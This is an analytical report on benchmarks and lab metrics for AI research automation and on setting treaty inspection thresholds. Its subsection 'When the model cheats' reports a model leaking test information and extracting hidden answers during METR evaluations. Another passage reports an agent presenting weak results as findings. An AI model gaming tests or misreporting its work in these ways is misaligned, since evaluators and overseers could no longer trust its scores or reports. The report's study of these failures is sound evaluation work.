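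OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It also wrote that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It now deals with persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be changing its approach, and that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue".

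The decision is reasonable for a company that wants to prevent mass casualties, but it is little help in designing a treaty. The framework's criteria are based on severe harm, so they can miss capabilities that would help one state dominate others, which an inspection threshold has to catch. A foreign state that quietly brought a friendly party to power would kill nobody and might cause no economic damage, yet it could gain more than it would from a destructive cyberattack. The framework also has no category for military planning.

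### How do the two capabilities fare on the tests of decisiveness?

| Test | Military planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Possibly large in a conventional war, but unmeasured | Large in a willing conversation, very small in the one long covert trial |
| Speed | Could jump when planning depth passes that of common traps | Fast for one person, slow for a whole electorate |
| Duration | Unknown; rivals may soon build planners as deep | Most of the effect on opinion fades within months |
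| Absence of a counter | Doubtful; reserves, spare supply routes and nuclear retaliation remain | Fails; the target can argue back, expose the campaign or block it |
| Convertibility | Needs forces that can carry out the plan and commanders who trust it | Weak; a change of opinion has to become a change of policy |

The case for listing military planning is stronger than the case for listing persuasion. The jump that Pruet and colleagues describe is plausible, and a state that could reliably trap its opponent's army might win a conventional war quickly. But a treaty cannot set a threshold for an ability that no public test measures and that neither side would let the other examine in realistic conditions.

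A separate threshold for planning may also be less necessary than it looks. Pruet and colleagues observe that models have tended to improve at mathematics, programming and writing together, and they infer that whoever reaches one threshold first will probably reach many others first. If planning follows the same pattern, inspections aimed at automated research would usually catch the models that plan best. But they would miss a specialized system that a military trained on its own secret exercises.

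Persuasion does not belong on the list at present. Fearon's exception for highly effective mind control still applies, because a model that could control a rival's leaders would pass every test in the table. Current models are a long way from that. States that fear foreign interference would do better to agree on a ban on covert influence operations, which would apply whatever model the operators used. The case for a threshold would be stronger if a long field trial found covert effects of ten points instead of one, or if models began to win concessions from experienced negotiators who had something real to lose.

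## What do benchmarks of research engineering and autonomy measure?

Researchers have built many public tests of automated AI research, the leading candidate for an inspection threshold, but none of military planning. In most of these tests, an AI agent (a model that can run programs and use tools over many steps) receives a task, a computer and a time limit, and a program scores the work it submits. Research engineering benchmarks use tasks from building and training models, while autonomy benchmarks measure how large a task an agent can finish without help.

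### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website that posts datasets and prediction problems, and teams compete for the best score. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 finished Kaggle competitions into a benchmark. In one, competitors predict how quickly the RNA in a COVID-19 vaccine breaks down.

The agent gets the competition's description and data, a machine with one graphics chip, and 24 hours. It must train a model to make the predictions, because the rules forbid it from writing in answers from memory. A program then ranks the agent's predictions against a saved copy of the human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in a competition with 1,000 or more teams, but only the top 40% in one with fewer than 250. The headline score is the share of attempts that win any medal.

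Only nine people had ever won 75 Kaggle medals, so a perfect score would be well beyond nearly every human competitor. But agents can use methods that did not exist when the humans competed. The best agent in October 2024 ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and won medals in 16.9% of attempts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the best score had reached 64% by February 2026.

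The original experiments also show how much elicitation matters. GPT-4o won medals in 0.8% of attempts with one general-purpose scaffold, 4.4% with another, and 8.7% with a scaffold built for Kaggle. An inspector who used only the first scaffold would have understated the model's ability more than tenfold. Allowing o1-preview eight attempts per competition instead of one raised its score from 16.9% to 34.1%. Extra hardware made little difference, since GPT-4o did not seem to take account of a second chip.

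### Engineering against the clock

METR's RE-Bench has only seven problems, but it compares agents with people more directly. Human experts and agents work on the same machine-learning engineering problems under time limits, and a program scores their solutions. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, agents of 2024 and 2025 beat the experts under short limits but lost under long ones. Speed probably explains part of this, since an agent often writes in one go what a person builds up in stages, so a short limit hurts the person more. With a long limit, the ability to keep finding improvements matters more. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no RE-Bench results for later models, so it is unclear whether the experts would still win under long limits.

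*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) uses a similar design with 36 tasks, including developing models and writing fast code for graphics chips. In each task, the agent has a limited time to improve a working program that is deliberately inefficient or weak. An expert's solution serves as the reference. Because results on long tasks can vary widely between runs, seven models attempted every task three times, for 756 runs in total.

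### One PaperBench task from instructions to score

PaperBench tests whether an agent can repeat published research. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, chose 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. One of them, *What Will My Model Forget?*, studies a side effect of correcting a language model. Training the model to fix one mistake can make it fail on questions that it used to answer correctly, and the paper tests ways of predicting which ones. An attempt to replicate it goes as follows:

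1. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It may browse the internet but may not look at the authors' own code.
2. It writes code for the paper's experiments, along with a script that runs all of them.
3. The testers copy its work to a fresh computer and run the script there. This helps them tell real results from numbers that the agent merely typed in.
4. An AI model grades the outcome against a checklist that the agent has never seen.

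The checklists for the 20 papers have 8,316 items in total, and each checklist took several weeks to write together with one of the paper's authors. For this paper, one item is whether the agent wrote code to generate predictions with a particular language model. Another is whether the script ran a simplified version of a forecasting method on every dataset. A third is whether the recorded scores show that the simplification made the forecasts worse, as the paper had found.

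The items form a tree. Each item scores 1 or 0, and each branch scores the weighted average of whatever is beneath it. Suppose, with invented weights, that one branch has an item for writing code (weight 1), an item for running it (weight 1) and an item for matching the paper's result (weight 2). An agent that writes and runs correct code but gets a different result scores 50% on that branch. If the rest of the checklist weighs three times as much and the agent scores 20% there, its overall score is

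(1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 27.5%.

PaperBench gives partial credit, which makes it sensitive to small improvements. But an agent may earn its entire score for code, without reproducing a single finding. If a treaty set a limit at, say, 30%, there would be no simple way to explain what a model at that level can do.

The best agent in the original PaperBench tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with PhDs in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for PaperBench, so the human lead dates from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. They found later results for CORE-Bench, an easier test in which the agent receives the original code and data. The top score on its hardest tasks was 21% in 2024. A late-2025 model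 reached 78%, and the test's maintainers now consider it solved.

Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt, while the AI grader did it for about $66. Its grades matched those of human graders fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a treaty, the two governments would have to agree on whose model does the grading, and then make sure the model under inspection had not learned to get higher grades than its work deserved.

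### How a time horizon works

A score of 64% on one benchmark and 21% on another cannot be compared. METR tried to solve this by expressing difficulty as human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. The agent then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

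*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *P* is one half.

For a model with *h* = 16 hours and *β* = 0.6, the odds of success rise by a factor of *e*^0.6, or about 1.82, each time the task's length halves. Going from even odds to four to one, which is an 80% chance, takes ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31 halvings, so the 80% horizon is 16 / 2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours. By the same calculation, the model is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

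A time horizon measures how much human labor an agent can replace at a given success rate (METR, 2026). A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that the agent works for 16 hours, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. The people in the comparison resemble new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of someone already working on the project. At a 50% success rate, the agent's chance of success still varies from task to task. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

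METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists more recent estimates from METR's data file, including a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
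|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

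Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The confidence intervals overlap, so the reversal may be due to chance, but it shows that a treaty would have to state a success rate as well as a number of hours. A high success rate matters more if nobody checks the agent's work. A model that succeeds at 80% of its tasks has an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right, unless it notices and fixes its own mistakes.

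### Why do the intervals widen?

METR estimated the time horizon of the early Claude Mythos Preview to be at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more and only five take 16 hours or more.

To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks on both sides of that length. Suppose they have five tasks of 20 hours each, and the model completes three. With so few tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If *β* is 0.6, those rates correspond to 50% horizons of 2.6 hours and 560 hours. If the model instead completed 30 out of 50 such tasks, the range of horizons would shrink to 16 to 65 hours. METR also has many shorter tasks. Successes on those rule out the lowest horizons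 but do much less to limit the highest, which is why the interval for Mythos Preview extends much further above the estimate than below it.

In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its suite from 14 to 31. With the revised suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

The revision also changed the results for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A threshold in hours therefore means little unless the treaty also fixes the task suite, but a fixed suite will eventually have no tasks that are hard for new models.

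METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates of human completion times for the other 26. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, about a year and a half of full-time labor for one person, and more if some attempts failed.

### When the model cheats

The June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into a different problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

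- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours).
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours).
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. As of October 2026, METR's public list had no time horizon for any model newer than Mythos Preview, according to Metavert.

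GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed an inspection with a 16-hour threshold under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating on a task as failure, but failed it under the other two rules. The usual rule makes sense for measuring useful work. But a model that cheats on a task might have succeeded without cheating, so the rule can produce a false pass. The ability to find holes in a test environment is also a reason for concern.

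Testers also have to detect cheating. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. This is one reason an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes to be illegitimate, according to Metavert, which cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026.

### Saturation

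METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for the winter of 2025–26 called even the expanded time-horizon suite "nearly saturated". Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports how the company tested the model, had already described all of its AI research evaluations as close to saturation. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. That left one task of this length on which a better model could show improvement.

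Anthropic has since relied more on other evidence, such as how quickly its models' scores rise on a capability index and what its employees say about using the models. METR (2026) found that the employee survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and how the company framed the questions.

These benchmarks are most useful to an inspector when models score low. A model that cannot finish a day's engineering cannot run an AI laboratory, so a low score on a careful test is good evidence that the model falls short of a threshold for automated research. When a benchmark saturates, with the best models scoring near the maximum, inspectors can no longer use it to clear those models. High scores also do not prove that the models have crossed the threshold, because research involves much more than engineering.

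In MirrorCode, a harder test that METR built with Epoch AI, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, agents could already complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. The agents did best where they could check their progress with little effort, and they were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgment or a model of what an adversary would do.

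### Can agents do open-ended research?

A benchmark task usually comes with a number to improve, but researchers often have to decide what to measure. One way to test whether an AI can do this is to send papers it wrote to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. One of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But reviewers are inconsistent. When a leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit many papers and report only the successes.

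In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. Researchers graded an agent's attempts to answer the questions behind their own unpublished papers. Salvaggio cites this experiment as evidence against rapid self-improvement. It covered two papers, and for each question the agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credits for experiments.

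The researchers rejected both attempts, with overall ratings of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent proposed hypotheses much like theirs, but it tested them on small datasets, some of which it had made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. In both runs, it gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized its research design, it added caveats to the paper instead of changing the design. It finished with more than half the money unspent. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding, failed in nearly all the same ways.

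Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Still, Kirgis and colleagues describe specific errors, such as ignoring limits on the paper's length, that are hard to attribute to the reviewers' taste.

A better system can do much more with the same model. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe ScientistTwo, a research pipeline from Google that also used Claude Opus 4.8 for coding and experiments. It improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems taken from conference papers, and nine human reviewers judged a sample of its papers to be about as good as accepted human ones. It cost about $3,800 per problem, close to the budget in the shadow evaluations. The main difference from those evaluations may be that each problem came with a dataset and a program to score the results. If so, Opus 4.8 could already do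 publishable research once somebody had decided what counted as success, and the shadow evaluations were hard because the agent had to decide this itself.

Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Terminal-Bench Science, released in 2026, has 70 tasks from real scientific work, such as running simulations and fitting models to data. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, while the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scores 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Because these tasks have clear answers, the newer models could still fail a shadow evaluation, but their higher scores are a good reason to repeat the experiment.

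An inspectorate could not easily make shadow evaluations routine, because it would need a supply of good unpublished papers and several days of work from the experts who wrote them. If those experts worked in one of the rival states, the other state might reject their verdict.

### Which steps of AI research do the tests cover?

The table divides AI research into five steps and shows which of them each test covers.

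| Test | Choosing questions | Designing experiments | Writing code | Running large training | Interpreting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| RE-Bench | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| PaperBench | No | No | Yes | No | Slightly |
| METR's time-horizon suite | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Shadow evaluations | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

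In MLE-bench and RE-Bench, the goal is fixed, but the agent decides what to try next and has to learn from the results. The agent has even less to decide in PaperBench, because the paper already describes the experiments. Graders check whether the agent's results match the paper's, so the agent has little to interpret. In the shadow evaluations, the agent received the main question but chose its own hypotheses.

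Two tests from autumn 2026 cover the parts of research that the older ones neglect. *rTaste* (2026) evaluates judgment early in research, when a researcher has to decide which ideas are worth testing. *ARE-bench* (2026) draws its tasks from researchers' real working sessions.

No public test in the table covers large training runs, because they cost too much. MLE-bench gives the agent one chip for a day, while training a leading model can take thousands of chips for months. PostTrainBench, another 2026 benchmark, has agents carry out the later stages of training, but only on small models. An agent that does well on these tests might still miss a fault that appears only at full scale, and no company would risk a real training run to test for that. Evidence on this step has to come from inside the companies. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later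 training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

The missing steps matter because they limit how much a model can speed up research as a whole, as Amdahl's law describes. Suppose that each of the five steps takes a fifth of the total time, and that a model writes code ten times faster than people do. If people do everything else at their old speed, research goes only 1.2 times faster. If the model is also ten times faster at designing experiments and interpreting results, research goes 2.2 times faster. If it is ten times faster at all five steps, research goes ten times faster. A model could have a near-perfect score on MLE-bench in all three cases.

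## How is the speed-up of research measured inside a laboratory?

The pace of research depends on the whole organization, not just the model that a benchmark tests. Inspectors who tested only the model would see no difference between two companies running it, even if one did research much faster because it had more chips, better data, or staff who chose better experiments.

A simple formula shows how large the difference can be. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

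*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45.

Here *L* is research labor, human and AI together, and *C* is the computing power available for research. Suppose AI makes the researchers at two laboratories four times as productive. If one laboratory also quadruples its computing power, it progresses four times as fast. If the other laboratory's computing power stays the same, it progresses 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

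Uplift, which is how much more people achieve with an AI system than without it, differs from the acceleration factor, which is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. A company that doubled its staff and its chips might have a high acceleration factor with no uplift. If discoveries were getting harder to make, a company might get a large uplift from AI and still only keep up its old pace.

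### Counting code

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share is a poor measure of speed, because an engineer who dictates every detail to the model and one who lets it work alone for a day can both report that AI wrote 80% of their code.

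The amount of code is slightly more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and a short calculation suggests by how much. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. A standard economic model then gives

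output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, a researcher's output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If the laboratory's chips stay the same, Greenblatt's formula then gives progress about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55).

Even this may overstate the speed-up, because AI tends to write longer programs. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. The table uses a middle value of 1.8, and its last row also includes an invented assumption that half of the remaining code is useless.

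| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Increase in a researcher's output | Increase in the laboratory's rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Needs 1.8 times as many lines for the same function | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Also, half of the remainder is useless | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

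When code is easier to produce, people tend to take on work they would once have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.) The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they probably did little to speed up development of the next model.

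The calculation could also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If every program needed a fixed amount of human thought to be useful, even instant coding could at most double a researcher's useful output. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that researchers can partly replace thought with code, by trying ideas they would otherwise have debated, or that they don't need much of the code.

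### Counting work that people no longer supervise

A better sign of automation is how much work AI does without close direction. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic put the share of its work done by AI with little supervision at 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% took no human time and everything else stayed the same, research would go 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger. It could be smaller if the unsupervised work was mostly unimportant.

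Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. This would help outsiders follow trends within one company. Comparing companies would be harder unless they agreed on what counts as supervision and on whether to count tasks, hours or lines of code.

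Anthropic also examines its employees' working sessions with Claude. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged success, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

Anthropic also tested the models' research judgment. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude that knew how the session had ended compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice as better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. These percentages do not mean that the models had better judgment than the researchers, because the test included only moments when the researchers chose badly. The improvement between the two models is more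 informative than either score.

### Asking the staff

It seems natural to ask employees how much AI helps them, since they know their own work well. The speed-ups they report have grown quickly. According to *wunan's Shortform*, a forum post, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median uplift of two times and a mean above three. In March 2026, the median among 130 research employees was about four times with Mythos Preview. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October staff estimated the uplift at about 12 times with the best internal model. That figure comes from informal polls on the company's chat system, in which people voted with emoji.

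METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took about 20% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models in the trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence of how useful current ones are. But the trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

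Survey design also adds errors. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer. METR recommended offering more granular answer options.

Controlled trials avoid the problem of self-reports but have become harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions new data from a follow-up study of how AI speeds up developers. Many developers in the study no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most, which makes the measured benefit too small. Trials also time separate tasks, while a laboratory's pace depends on how those tasks fit together. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the chips to run it.

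### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The remaining approach is to check whether the company's models are improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project ran for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and took up the working time of roughly 2.5 METR employees. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR could not test the unreleased models itself.

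Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's finding. METR is uncertain how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to open-ended work.

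The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of a capability index designed by Epoch AI. METR estimated several acceleration factors from it:

| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from assumptions about how difficult the tasks are, because a capability index has no natural unit. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on easy tasks and now gain 10 a year on hard ones. If analysts decide that the hard tasks are twice as far apart in difficulty as they had assumed, the recent gain becomes 20 points and the acceleration factor rises from 1 to 2, although the ranking of the models stays the same. Most of METR's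 alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so analysts cannot choose among them from the data alone.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The estimated speed-up also depends on the chosen starting date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates from April 2026, when few models had followed the apparent change in pace. If the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. A single strong model, Mythos Preview, had a large effect on both estimates, especially the one based on the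 shorter period.

Mythos Preview might have been a one-time jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits METR's data quite well. If the earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, the next year would bring about 29 more points at a steady 1.9 times that rate, about 25 at 1.63 times, and only 15.5 if growth returned to the earlier rate after the jump.

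Data on unreleased models make a single jump less likely. METR dated each model from the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the data include models that the public never saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump, but that the internal models rule it out. The need for data on internal models is a serious difficulty for any outside monitor who relies on product releases.

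METR also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that these details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, because a good explanation of how a laboratory doubled its pace would also help a rival speed up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

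### Was it AI or computing power?

Training runs use more computing power every year, which improves models even if nobody has a new idea. Steady growth in computing power contributes to progress both before and after the speed-up, so computing power could explain the speed-up only if it began growing faster. METR had internal data on training compute and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the speed-up.

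Suppose the earlier rate of progress was 1, with computing power and better algorithms each contributing 0.5. If the rate is now 1.9 and computing power still contributes 0.5, algorithms must contribute 1.4. Algorithmic progress is then 2.8 times as fast as before, though the models are improving only 1.9 times as fast.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In this example, that is 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so the acceleration factor would be about 1.2 without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR believes that hiring and other causes unrelated to AI mattered more in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although staff described early signs of such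 contributions.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers must work if AI doubles the overall rate of progress. She estimates that algorithms must then improve roughly two to three times as fast. She assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so labor must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Later discoveries are also harder to make, so the uplift needed to sustain the new pace grows over time. Her tentative estimate for October 2026 is ten times, close to the 12 times in the staff polls.

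This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the polls are very rough evidence and Cotra's calculation depends on how much computing power the researchers had. If research compute had also risen to three times its earlier trend, a threefold increase in labor would be enough to triple algorithmic progress under Greenblatt's formula.

Tadepalli argues that something like this probably happened. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research compute is different because it includes all the smaller experiments researchers run to test ideas. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. If labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain under the formula and compute for 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI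 and 36% to research compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, identifies its main weakness, that extra chips may get more expensive as the company diverts them from training and customers. Anthropic would then have added fewer chips, and AI would account for more of the acceleration.

Both percentages could be right, because they are answers to different questions. If Anthropic moved chips into research only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was the original cause of the whole 80%, but a limit on research compute might still have prevented nearly half of it. Tadepalli's question is more useful for a treaty, because inspectors can count chips and a government can restrict them.

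### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, contains a capability threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold covers automated research in fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research.

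A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which it defines with two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress. The comparison is with the rate it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.
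- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as was previously made in two. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold. If computing power still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, so doubling the staff's productivity would fall well short of doubling the rate of progress.

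In April 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its progress by well under a factor of two. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version.

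METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading the policy and METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

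Anthropic amended the filing on November 10 to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy counts an expected doubling the same as an observed one, so the company and Cotra agree on the result and differ only over the evidence.

Anthropic's caution about the observed rate has a fair basis. Brinsa notes that the company's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained earlier rate. If that rate were, hypothetically, 18 points a year instead of 15.5, growth of 29 points a year would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.6. But the August wording gave readers a false sense of precision. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with an uncertainty range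 of 1.3 to 3, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The word "expect" lets the company act before a doubling has lasted long enough to measure, which is useful when each generation of models helps build the next. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and the forecasts METR saw were among the material Anthropic removed.

### Google DeepMind reports a steady pace

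In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

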